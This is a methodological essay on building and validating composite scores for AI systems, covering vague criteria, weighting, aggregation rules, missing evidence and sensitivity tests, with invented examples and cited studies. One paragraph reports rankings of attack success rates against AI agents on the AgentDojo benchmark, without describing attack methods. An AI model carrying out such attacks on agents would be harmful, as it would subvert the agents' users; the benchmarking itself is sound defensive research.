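The vaguest criteria may well be the ones that matter most. Suppose raters score a company on whether it has published a safety framework, named a person responsible for it, and put in place safeguards adequate to the risk. They will quickly agree on the first two but disagree on the third, because it requires them to judge how large the risk is and how well the safeguards work. Dropping the criteria that raters disagree on would remove the third and make the score more reliable, but the score would then mostly measure paperwork, and a company with inadequate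 safeguards could get full marks.

Roy and colleagues report some narrowing of this kind. Choosing criteria by human preference cut the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt from 58% to 34%, and the number of independent dimensions the rubric measured from 15 to 11. They also say that PReMISE isn't meant for minimum safety requirements or other rules that should override preferences. This exception matters because people may well prefer an answer that leaves out an inconvenient warning.

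A strict filter can also delete sound criteria just because the evaluators tested more systems. Some evaluators keep a criterion only if all the judges agree about every system. With three judges who each make independent errors 4.5% of the time, Chen and colleagues calculate that this rule keeps about a quarter of the criteria when there are ten systems, 6.5% when there are 20, and 0.4% when there are 40. Real criteria disappear more slowly because some are easier to judge than others, but the rule still deletes more of them as systems are added. CalibratedRubric avoids much of this with a softer threshold, but acknowledges that consistent judging is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion.

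Before dropping a vague criterion, the makers should check whether a majority of the expert panel called it essential. If so, low agreement is a reason to repair it or report it separately. If they still drop it, they should give the score a narrower name, such as "Published safety policies" for the company scorecard without its third criterion.

### Scoring under every admissible reading

Sometimes a vague criterion is essential and no single reading of it should be preferred over the others. Dong and colleagues point out that vague wording can be useful because it lets a rule adapt to circumstances its writers didn't foresee and leaves room for judgment in unusual cases. It's less clear that vagueness helps people agree on a rule. In two large public discussions, the researchers found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

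The makers can then keep the criterion, write down each admissible reading, and have raters score every system under each one. In the invented example, suppose the original raters counted any warning as responsible. Under a stricter reading, raters count only warnings that fit the user's question, and A's rating falls from 90 to 75 because many of its warnings are generic. Under a third reading, raters look for practical advice.

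| Reading of "responsible manner" | Ratings for A, B, C | Composite scores for A, B, C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning counts | 90, 65, 70 | 75, 72.5, 68.75 | A |
| Only relevant warnings count | 75, 65, 70 | 71.25, 72.5, 68.75 | B |
| Practical advice counts | 80, 75, 70 | 72.5, 75, 68.75 | B |

Under the stricter reading, A falls to 71.25 and B leads with 72.5. A claim about the ranking is secure only if it holds under every admissible reading, so neither "A is best" nor "B is best" is secure. But C comes last under all of them, so a health service can safely rule it out as far as this criterion is concerned. It can also choose between A and B if it knows which kind of responsibility its patients need.

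With several vague criteria, the combinations multiply quickly. Four criteria with three readings each give 81 versions of the score. For a weighted average, there's no need to calculate them all, because A's lead over B is a sum of separate parts:

lead = Σ wᵢ(A's rating on criterion i − B's rating on criterion i)

The validator can pick the reading of each criterion that is worst for A and add up the results. If A still leads, it leads under every combination of readings. In the example, A's advantage is 5 points on accuracy, -10 on refusal, -10 on honesty and, at worst, 5 on responsible manner, so A trails by 10/4 = 2.5 points. This test can be too harsh when readings are correlated. Someone who reads "responsible" strictly may read "honest" strictly too, so some of the worst combinations may not represent anyone's view.

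*What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) applies a similar approach to real results. It compares five ways of calculating how often attacks succeed in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. The calculations differ in which attempts they count and how they average them. Claude 3.5 had the lowest attack success rate, and so the best result, under all five. Gemini 2.0 beat GPT-4o-mini under three, including the published one (20.8% compared with 27.2%), but lost under the other two, so the full ranking depends on which calculation is used.

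The same approach can help in choosing LLM judges. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that, on Thai bar exam essays, judges agreed where the marking rules prescribed an answer and diverged where they didn't. It recommends comparing judges with several legitimate human readings instead of one average, and reporting which readings the judges miss. The study covers only three questions, but this recommendation makes sense more generally.

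### Who decides which readings are admissible

The list of readings can decide the result. If the makers of the invented score admit only "any warning counts", A's lead is secure, but they can undo it by adding either of the other readings. Qin and Tong note that adding readings can only increase the number of possible answers, which gives people a reason to admit few readings if they want a firm conclusion and many if they want to discredit it. In one of their exploratory checks, on the search benchmark BEIR, two of three pairwise comparisons were stable with five readings, and none were stable with 25.

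The makers should therefore settle the list of possible readings before anyone sees the results. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) makes the same point about sets of possible weights, warning that a set chosen afterwards "provides another way to select a favorable ranking".

It also matters who helps decide what a vague criterion means. Developers of the rated systems can explain what a reading would require of them, but they shouldn't have a vote. The score's makers know what they intended, but readers may reasonably have understood something else. Dong and colleagues recommend judging ambiguity with a diverse, broadly representative group of the people a rule affects. For medical advice, that group would include patients as well as clinicians, since patients may care more about practical help and clinicians more about caution.

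A group like this still needs a test for which readings to include, or any preference that someone holds could be added. Each proposed reading should come with a written definition, an argument that it fits the criterion's wording and purpose, and a few cases where it would lead to a different rating than the other readings. "Is polite" fails this test for "responsible manner", because a polite answer can recommend a dangerous dose. A malfunctioning judge's ratings don't count as another reading either, and Qin and Tong record such cases as reliability problems.

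Some proposed readings will remain in dispute. Qin and Tong sort candidate readings into admitted, disputed and excluded, and report results first for the admitted readings and then with the disputed ones added. In the AgentDojo ranking, all three places are stable under the two admitted readings, and second and third place become uncertain only when the three disputed readings are added. Reporting both results lets readers keep the full ranking if they reject the disputed readings, or only first place if they accept them.

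If a score is already public, a validator can't settle how to read its criteria before the results are known. The validator can still give the criteria and their stated purpose to people who haven't seen the ranking, and ask them to list the possible readings.

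## Choosing weights and a rule for combining ratings

Once the makers of a score have settled its criteria, they have to decide how much each one counts and which formula, or aggregation rule, combines the ratings. This is the sixth of ten steps in the OECD and JRC handbook. By then, the makers should have defined the quality they want to measure, chosen the data, dealt with missing data, studied how the criteria correlate and normalised the ratings (put them on a common scale). Afterwards, they should test how much the results depend on these choices. The handbook describes many ways to set weights but treats weights as value judgments whichever method produces them.

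In a weighted average, the weights determine how large a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If accuracy and refusal of harmful requests have equal weights, a ten-point gain in accuracy offsets a ten-point loss in refusal. If accuracy has twice the weight, a five-point gain is enough. Experts will find it easier to argue about a trade like this than about whether refusal should have a weight of 25%.

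Putting scores on a common scale doesn't by itself make such trades fair. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a legal score and a quantitative score that both run from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.05 may not mean the same improvement in each, and weighting them equally doesn't solve this.

### Equal weights

Equal weights are simple and easy to reproduce, and they give the score's designers little room to favour a system. They make sense when nobody can justify weighting one criterion more than another. But the result still depends on how the designers divided the rubric into criteria.

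Suppose a scorecard has six equally weighted domains, and the indicators within each domain count equally. An indicator in a domain of four has a weight of 1/6 × 1/4 = 4.2%, while one in a domain of ten has 1.7%. The first counts two and a half times as much, although nobody decided that it matters more. If the makers gave all indicators the same weight, the domain of ten would count two and a half times as much as the domain of four. They therefore have to choose whether to weight domains or indicators equally.

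The choice of weights can change which system scores higher. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) compares AI agents using 14 benchmarks in three domains (coding, co-work and reasoning). In one comparison, Grok leads Astra by 22.18 to 21.35 when every benchmark has the same weight, but Astra leads by 25.20 to 21.14 when every domain has the same weight.

*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, weights its six domains equally on the grounds that an agent ready for real use needs competence in every domain. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so a human resources task counts about twice as much as a procurement task. The need for competence in every domain is a good reason not to let the largest domain dominate, but it doesn't really support using an average, because an agent can then make up for incompetence in one domain by excelling in another.

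### Weights from experts

The simplest way to collect expert weights is to have each expert divide 100 points among the criteria. The handbook calls this budget allocation and recommends it for at most ten or twelve criteria, because experts struggle to compare more than that. The method lets experts apply their knowledge of the setting. For example, a clinician may know that patients rarely notice a confident mistake, and so give more weight to honesty about uncertainty.

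But experts often judge how important a criterion is in general, when the formula needs weights that reflect how much the differences between the systems' scores matter. An expert asked how important accuracy is may imagine a system that gets everything wrong and give accuracy most of the points. The three invented systems only range from 60 to 80 on accuracy, and the expert might care less about that difference than about the range in honesty. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes the general point that weights are preferences that depend on the range of the scores. The makers can show experts the range on each criterion without revealing which system got which rating.

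Averaging the experts' weights can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one expert gives accuracy 40% and the other three criteria 20% each, which puts A ahead of B by 3 points. Another gives accuracy 20%, refusal 40%, honesty 30% and responsible manner 10%, which puts B ahead by 3.5. Averaging their weights puts B ahead by 0.25, which looks like a near tie even though each expert's weights produce a different, clear winner. Publishing both sets of weights would give readers more information.

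Expert weights need checking too, since the weights in existing rubrics often agree only weakly with a panel's view of what is essential.

### Weights from data

Some methods calculate the weights from the ratings, so nobody has to state a preference. A common choice is the first principal component, which Ren and colleagues used to measure capability. It gives more weight to criteria that vary together, largely regardless of their importance. In the invented example, honesty about uncertainty correlates negatively with the other three criteria. The first component would give it the opposite sign from accuracy, so a system would lose points for being honest. A larger sample with the same pattern would have the same problem. The method is better suited to criteria that each reflect one underlying quality than to criteria that together make up that quality.

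Another approach, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each system the weights that suit it best. If a system still does badly, the choice of weights isn't the reason. Without limits on the weights, however, the method hardly separates the invented systems, because all the weight could go on accuracy for A, refusal for B and honesty for C, and each would come first.

Weights fitted to a later outcome, such as harm to patients, have the strongest justification because they can be tested against that outcome and found wrong. But few safety scores have such an outcome, and a substitute can easily be circular. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), experts graded reports by three AI agents. One of the paper's alternative weightings set each grade's weight by how closely it correlated with a report's acceptance. But acceptance was itself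 determined by a formula based on those grades, so the correlations partly reflect the choice of formula.

### The weight in the formula and the weight in practice

A criterion's nominal weight is its weight in the formula. Its effective weight is its influence on the final scores, which depends on how much its ratings vary. In this invented scorecard, published policies have a nominal weight of 80% and incident response has 20%.

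| Company | Published policies (80%) | Incident response (20%) | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 91 | 30 | 78.8 |
| L | 89 | 50 | 81.2 |
| M | 89 | 70 | 85.2 |
| N | 91 | 90 | 90.8 |

The ranking follows incident response exactly. When two criteria are uncorrelated, as they are here, each one's share of the variance in the composite is

effective weight = w²σ² / (variance of the composite)

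where w is the nominal weight and σ² is the variance of the ratings. For policies this is 0.64 × 1.33 / 27.5 = 3%, which leaves 97% for incident response. The criterion with 80% of the weight hardly counts because the companies barely differ on it.

In *Ratings and Rankings* (2013), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measured a criterion's influence on a composite score by how much the score's variance would fall, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. They found that developers' stated weights were often a poor guide to this influence.

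A low effective weight isn't always a mistake. If four companies have equally good policies, policies shouldn't separate them, though it would be misleading to tell readers that the ranking mostly reflects policies. Ratings can also vary little because a criterion is vague, since raters who don't know what it means may give every company a middling mark. The criterion then has little influence on the ranking, however important the score's designers think it is.

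Standardising the ratings so that every criterion has the same spread brings the effective weights closer to the nominal ones, but it also magnifies trivial differences. In the table above, it would move K from last place to second because of a two-point lead on policies, which could easily be rater error. In the three-system example, it would shrink A's lead over B from 2.5 points to 0.015 standard deviations, practically a tie.

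Correlations change effective weights too. For a weighted average, a criterion's share of the variance is

effective weight = w × (covariance of the criterion with the composite) / (variance of the composite)

and these shares add up to 100%. In the three-system example, the shares are 82% for accuracy, 26% for refusal, 71% for responsible manner and -79% for honesty about uncertainty. All four criteria have a nominal weight of 25%. The share for honesty is negative because the composite ranks the systems A, B, C, while their honesty ratings put them in exactly the reverse order. A health service could reasonably assume that a quarter of the score rewards honesty, then use it to pick the least honest system.

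### Overlapping criteria and *Not All Criteria Matter*

Two criteria that cover the same quality double its weight. This is how a duplicate of "honesty about uncertainty" removed A's lead earlier. Partial overlap is harder to see. The consulting benchmark by Asthana and colleagues has separate criteria for whether facts are accurate and whether the agent calculated correctly. Ratings on the two correlate at 0.74, the highest of any pair. Asthana and colleagues point out that an agent that invents its input data will also get its calculations wrong. One invented figure can therefore lower its ratings on both criteria.

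The handbook recommends using correlations to check for this kind of double counting, but someone still has to read the criteria, since correlated criteria aren't always duplicates.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tried to deal with both overlap between criteria and their unequal importance. In one of their examples, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing, because equal weights give the wrong answer two points for style and the correct answer only one for accuracy.

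Their method works as follows:

1. A language model sees the user's question and the whole rubric, and judges which of two criteria should count for more. It does this for every pair, in both orders.
2. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion gets a fixed ratio α over the other, such as 2. Otherwise the pair counts as equal.
3. The ratios form a matrix, and its principal eigenvector gives the weights. If the ratios are consistent with each other, these weights reproduce them exactly.
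4. If the ratios are too inconsistent, the model reconsiders every pair with its earlier reasons in view. The new ratios replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

Suppose the Paris rubric had only those three criteria, and the model rated correctness as more important than each of the other two, which it rated as equal. With α = 2, the weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers would tie. With α = 3, they would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer would win. One essential criterion outweighs all the minor ones together only if α is larger than the number of minor ones. In a rubric with one essential criterion and 13 minor ones, α would have to be above 13, so this method can't replace a separate rule for failures that should disqualify an answer.

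Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks made up of pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other. All methods used the same criteria and pass-or-fail verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.612 |
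| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 0.720 | 0.762 |

The 5.79% improvement that the paper highlights is its largest relative gain, a rise of 4.2 percentage points from 72.0% to 76.2%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.7%. Asking the model for all the weights at once gave 73.2%. A rival method that reduces the weight of correlated criteria, without considering importance, reached 74.7%, so correcting for overlap alone gave nearly two-thirds of the average improvement.

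These gains are modest but held with most combinations of models, although accuracy on ResearchQA fell slightly when GPT-4.1-mini gave the verdicts. Yang and colleagues chose α and the limit on inconsistency separately for each benchmark, which may exaggerate the gains, but they found that accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

It's less clear that the method would suit a safety score. The paper warns that the model may not know enough to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare. The method also has the model rank a "vague umbrella" criterion below a specific one. This makes sense when the rubric's specific items cover everything the vague one does, but "responsible manner" may be both vague and essential, and the method would reduce its weight because of its wording.

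### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

The aggregation rule determines whether a system can compensate for a low rating. The average allows this without limit. The geometric mean multiplies the ratings and takes a root:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

The weights here are exponents, so unlike fixed multipliers, they can affect the ranking. Other rules use the lowest rating as the score, or set the score to zero if a system fails a particular requirement. The table shows the invented systems' scores under four rules, with equal weights for the rules that use them.

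| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 72.5 | 68.75 | A |
| Geometric mean | 74.2 | 72.3 | 68.4 | A |
| Minimum | 60 | 65 | 60 | B |
| Average, but zero if honesty is below 65 | 0 | 72.5 | 68.75 | B |

In an average, a point is worth the same wherever a system gains it. If A's honesty rating fell from 60 to 30, a total gain of 30 points on other criteria would restore its score. In a geometric mean, equal percentage changes are worth the same instead. A would have to double its accuracy to 160 to make up for the halved honesty rating through accuracy alone, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The handbook gives the example of a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another with 6 on everything. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

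If the composite score is the minimum rating, high ratings elsewhere can't make up for the weakest one. This suits a chain of safeguards in which one failure lets an attacker through. It suits medical advice less well, since a small improvement in a system's lowest rating would raise the score more than any improvement in the others.

In this example, the minimum has the advantage of putting B first under all three readings of "responsible manner" set out earlier, while the leader under the average depends on the reading. A's lowest rating is always its 60 for honesty, which the disputed criterion doesn't affect. With other ratings, the vague criterion could decide the result under the minimum too.

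The stricter rules also require stronger assumptions about the ratings. If a rater lowers every rating by the same amount, the differences between systems' averages stay the same, but the differences between their geometric means can change because a geometric mean depends on where zero is. A common way to normalise ratings is to set the worst system on each criterion to 0 and the best to 100. Each of the three invented systems is worst on some criterion, so all three would then have a geometric mean of zero.

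The minimum depends heavily on chance errors. Suppose a system deserves 70 on all four criteria, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. Its average will be about 70, but its lowest rating will be about 60, because the minimum is the rating with the most negative error. With 37 criteria, the lowest would be about 49. Using the minimum also assumes that a 60 for honesty is worse than a 65 for responsible manner, but the difference may only mean that raters were stricter about honesty.

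### A zero for one failure in the consulting benchmark

Asthana and colleagues' benchmark shows how much a zero-on-failure rule can matter. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 70 consulting tasks. Half of each score is the share of factual and formatting checks that the model's report passed. The other half is an expert's average rating on five criteria, each rated from 0 to 3. The strict rule reduces the whole score to zero if any criterion gets a zero, and the relaxed rule does not.

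| Agent | Strict score | Relaxed score | Reports with a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.44 | 61.51 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.56 | 57.15 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.53 | 50.18 | 29 of 70 |

Claude gains 11.65 points under the relaxed rule, and its gap to o3 narrows from 22.9 to 11.3 points, but their order stays the same. Some passages in the paper give the reverse order, which contradicts its tables and headline results. The paper's alternative weights change no agent's strict score by more than 1.5 points, so the choice of rule affects scores far more than the choice of weights here.

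The strict rule barely affects o3 because only seven of its reports had any zeros, and those seven had zeros on all five criteria, so the rule could hardly lower their scores. Claude's failed reports had about two zeros each, and the rule lowered their scores by an average of 28 points. Whether that penalty is fair depends on how the score will be used. A client may well have no use for a polished report based on invented figures, but someone studying what the agents can do would want to know that the rest of the report was sound.

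Vague criteria make the strict rule risky, because lowering one rating from 1 to 0 reduces a report's whole score to zero. Under the relaxed rule, the same change lowers the score by 3.3 points. One expert graded each report and another reviewed the grades, but no second expert rated the reports independently, so the paper has no measure of how often two experts would agree on a zero. The strict rule is safest when raters have already applied the criteria consistently in a trial and a second rater confirms each failure.

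The benchmark has a separate acceptance test, which requires an average rating of at least 2.5, a pass on at least 80% of the checks and no zeros. Asthana and colleagues found that the ban on zeros never rejected a report that the other requirements would have accepted, but kept it as a safeguard for future data. The ban can never change the outcome, because even a report with one zero and four perfect ratings averages 12/5 = 2.4, which is below the required 2.5. Makers of a score can find redundant rules like this by calculating the best result a system with one failure could get.

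### The AGI score under less forgiving averages

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a leading theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning and several kinds of memory, and gives each 10% of the score to emphasise breadth. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

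*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory supplies the domains but leaves the weights and the aggregation rule to the makers' discretion. An average lets strong mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and recalculates the scores with a family of averages:

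Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more. Setting p to 0 gives the geometric mean, and -1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati also averages the results over all values of p from -1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27 | 58 |
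| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged over p from -1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's starting score for GPT-5 is 58, one point above the original, but the difference hardly matters and the main finding is sound. GPT-5 is "58% of the way to AGI" only if strengths can make up for missing abilities. It still scores higher than GPT-4 under every rule that doesn't reduce both scores to zero.

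The exact figures under the stricter rules mean much less. A geometric mean is zero if any rating is zero, so GPT-5 scores 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of the full mark. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39, and with one-billionth about 8. Fourati describes this floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but no memory test can distinguish one-millionth from one-billionth.

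The combined figure of 24 depends on the same floor and on the range of p. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 would give roughly 45. Fourati supports 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which were about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different scales, so the numbers can be close by coincidence.

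The level at which a rule applies matters too. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is an average that includes a zero for adapting to feedback. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean within this domain would give 19% with the original weights or about 5% with equal ones. Anyone who argues that a missing ability should pull down the total has to say whether this applies to ten broad domains or to the dozens of skills within them.

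### Missing evidence

Raters often can't find the evidence a criterion asks for, so the score's makers have to decide what to enter. Suppose nobody could rate A's honesty about uncertainty. Entering zero would give A a composite of 60, and entering 100 would give it 85. Leaving the criterion out and averaging the other three would give it 80, which is 5 points more than it got when raters could rate its honesty about uncertainty, its weakest quality.

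*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) leaves out what raters can't assess and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. This is reasonable when a criterion doesn't apply to a task, but riskier when a company controls what raters can see, because the company can raise its score by withholding unfavorable information.

The AI Pluralism Index, from Rashid Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (2025), makes this choice visible. The paper shares part of its title with the review of 445 benchmark articles but is unrelated to it. The index rates how far the people affected by AI can influence its developers, under four equally weighted headings: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. It calculates three scores:

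- The evidence score counts every unknown item as 0, so it credits only what raters found.
- The known-only score averages the items for which raters found evidence.
- The optimistic score counts every unknown item as 1.

It also reports coverage, the share of items with evidence. Suppose one company has published evidence on two of ten items, with full marks on both, and another has published evidence on all ten, with full marks on seven and zero on three. The company that published less ranks higher on the known-only score, 1.0 to 0.7, but lower on the evidence score, 0.2 to 0.7.

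In the pilot results, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40% coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28%. The paper prints only known-only scores for companies, but if coverage was similar under all four headings, OpenAI's possible range would be about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that the missing items could easily reverse the order. The known-only scores support only the claim that OpenAI did better on the evidence raters found, which may have concerned different items for each company.

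Raters also need a clear rule for when to record "no" and when to record "unknown". The index leaves unknown items out of the known-only score, but its general rubric gives 0 for "no verifiable artifact", meaning no document that raters could check. A rater who finds nothing could therefore record either 0 or "unknown", and that choice would change the known-only score.

Mushkani recommends the evidence score for purchasing and safety-critical decisions, with minimum levels for each heading and for coverage. For research, Mushkani recommends the known-only score with its full range. The first recommendation seems right for a safety score, since a buyer can't rely on safeguards that nobody outside the company can check. But a low evidence score shows only that a company hasn't documented its safeguards publicly, and they may still be good.

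## Testing how far the ranking depends on single criteria and weights

Once the makers of a score have chosen its criteria, weights and aggregation rule, they should check whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking. Most of these checks need only a spreadsheet. In the invented example, A leads B by 75 to 72.5 with equal weights, and the checks show how much the criteria or weights would have to change for A to lose that lead.

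### Removing one criterion at a time

A leave-one-out test recomputes the ranking without each criterion in turn. Here each score is the average of the remaining three ratings.

| Criterion removed | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 72.5 | 68.75 | A, B, C |
| Accuracy | 73.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | A, then B and C tied |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 76.7 | 70 | 70 | A, then B and C tied |
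| Honesty about uncertainty | 80 | 73.3 | 65 | A, B, C |
| Responsible manner | 70 | 75 | 68.3 | B, A, C |

A loses first place only when "responsible manner" is removed, and B then leads by 5 points, twice A's original lead. A's first place therefore depends on the vaguest criterion in the rubric. B's second place is also less secure than it looked, because C catches up when either accuracy or refusal is removed.

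A change of winner when a criterion is removed is a warning sign if the criteria are meant to be symptoms of one quality, but is expected if they are ingredients. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rank 158 benchmarks by combining three ingredients: how well a benchmark separates models, how far current models are from the maximum score, and how widely the developers of capable models report results on it. The correlation between any two of these is below 0.5. Removing one moved the benchmarks by 11 to 16 places on average, and moved one benchmark by 82. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that each ingredient adds information, but this also means that someone who doesn't care how widely a benchmark is used should expect quite a different ranking.

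### The weight at which two systems change places

Removing a criterion sets its weight to zero, which few people would propose for one they consider essential. A more useful question is how far its weight would have to fall before the leader changed. This is the breakpoint weight. If A leads B by d points on one criterion and by an average of m points on the others, and the others share the remaining weight equally, then

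A's lead = w × d + (1 − w) × m

and the lead is zero when

w = −m / (d − m)

A leads B by 25 on responsible manner. On the other three criteria its leads are 5, −10 and −10, an average of −5. The breakpoint is therefore 5/30, so A leads overall only if responsible manner has more than 16.7% of the weight. The actual weight is 25%, so a fairly small disagreement about its importance would change the winner.

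A's lead is less sensitive to the weights on the other criteria. A stays ahead of B whatever the weight on accuracy, and falls behind B only if refusal or honesty gets more than 40% of the weight. C comes first only if honesty gets more than about 45%. Breakpoints like these are easy to discuss with non-statisticians. A health service can say whether honesty about uncertainty deserves nearly half the score without having to defend an exact figure.

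### Random weights

To find a breakpoint, a validator changes one weight and keeps the others equal to each other. To test combinations in which all the weights vary, the validator can draw many random sets of weights and count how often each system ranks first. One way to draw a set is to generate a number for each criterion from the same exponential distribution and divide each number by the sum, which makes every possible set of weights equally likely.

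With four criteria, A's share of wins over B can also be calculated exactly. A leads on responsible manner (by 25) and accuracy (by 5), and each contributes the cube of its lead, divided by the product of its differences from the other three leads:

25³ / (20 × 35 × 35) + 5³ / (−20 × 15 × 15) = 0.638 − 0.028 = 0.610

A therefore beats B under 61% of all possible weightings. When C is included, A comes first under 58%, B under 29% and C under 13%.

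These figures depend heavily on which weightings count as possible. With four criteria, half of all random weightings put more than half the weight on a single criterion, and hardly anyone would defend a medical score that gave refusal 70% of the weight. The next table shows how the figures change when every criterion must have a minimum weight.

| Minimum weight for each criterion | Share of weightings in which A beats B |
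|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 15% | 82% |
| 20% | 100% |

The ratings are the same in every row. Someone could report 61% to make A's lead look fragile or 100% to make it look certain. The makers should therefore choose the range of weights before they see the results, as with the list of admissible readings, and explain their choice. Publishing the results for a wider and a narrower range also helps.

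### Dominance

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. One system dominates another if its ratings are at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. No set of non-negative weights can then give it a lower weighted average. In the invented example, A is ahead of B on accuracy and responsible manner but behind on refusal and honesty, so neither dominates the other. A is ahead of C on every criterion except honesty, where it is behind, so A doesn't dominate C either.

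Dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added, because a single exception prevents it. But people who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on which criteria matter more, and that order can also settle a comparison. Suppose a health service ranks the criteria, from most to least important, as responsible manner, accuracy, refusal and honesty. A's leads over B in that order are 25, 5, −10 and −10, and the running totals are 25, 30, 20 and 10. Because every total is positive, A beats B under every set of weights that respects the order. If the service put honesty first, the running total would start at −10, and the order alone wouldn't guarantee A's lead.

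### Changing readings, weights and rule together

Testing one choice at a time can miss a change in the ranking that appears only when choices are combined. Suppose refusal has a weight of 38% and the other three criteria share the rest equally. A still leads under the ordinary average, by 74.1 to 73.8. A also leads under the geometric mean when all weights are equal. But when the geometric mean is combined with the 38% weight, B leads by 73.6 to 73.4.

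*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) sets out a method for varying all the choices at once. It works as follows for the invented score.

1. List the disputed choices and the defensible options for each. Here these are the three readings of responsible manner described earlier, two aggregation rules (the average and the geometric mean), and the weights.
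2. Decide how often to use each option. In this example, every reading, rule and set of weights is equally likely.
3. Pick one option for each choice at random and rank the systems.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and report how often each system takes each place.

With 10,000 runs, each percentage would be accurate to about one point. The example is small enough to calculate exactly.

| System | First | Second | Third |
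|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 37% | 25% |
| B | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| C | 14% | 19% | 67% |

(The percentages are rounded, so they may not add up to 100.)

B now comes first more often than A and is rarely last. The 47% is B's share of first places across the options on the list, not the probability that B is the best system, and a different list would give a different share. For example, the minimum rule always puts B first, so if a third of the runs used it, B's share would rise to 65%.

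The method also shows which choice affects the ranking most. Replacing the average with the geometric mean only lowers A's share of first places from 40% to 38%. The interpretation of "responsible manner" matters much more. Under the average, A comes first in 58% of runs if any warning counts, 36% if only relevant warnings count, and 26% if practical advice counts. The makers would therefore gain much more from settling what "responsible" means than from further debate about the formula.

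Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola divide the variance of a result among the choices that produce it. For A's lead over B under the average, the weights alone account for about three-quarters of the variance and the reading alone for about a sixth. The rest comes from their interaction, since a change of reading matters more when responsible manner has a large weight. The split depends on how widely the weights vary. If random weights stay closer to 25%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points instead of 19, the reading's share rises to 45%, almost as much as the weights' share.

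A fuller test would also allow for rating error by drawing a different panel of raters for each run.

### Why weights often matter little

In the invented example, the weights have a large effect because the systems are good at different things. When criteria correlate strongly, the same systems do well on all of them, so shifting weight between them changes little. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that as the number of positively correlated criteria grows, the scores from almost any two sets of positive weights become nearly perfectly correlated.

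The calculation is simple if every pair of criteria has the same correlation r and all the criteria have the same spread. For two sets of weights u and v, each adding up to 1, the correlation between the two composite scores is

(r + (1 − r)Σuᵢvᵢ) / √[(r + (1 − r)Σuᵢ²)(r + (1 − r)Σvᵢ²)]

Suppose four criteria have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the weights are reversed so that the least important criterion becomes the most important. If the correlation r between each pair of criteria is 0.8, the original and reversed composite scores still correlate at 0.98. That correlation falls to 0.67 if r is 0 and to 0.25 if r is −0.2. With any positive r, it approaches 1 as more criteria are added, because the sums in the formula shrink as long as the weight isn't concentrated in a few criteria.

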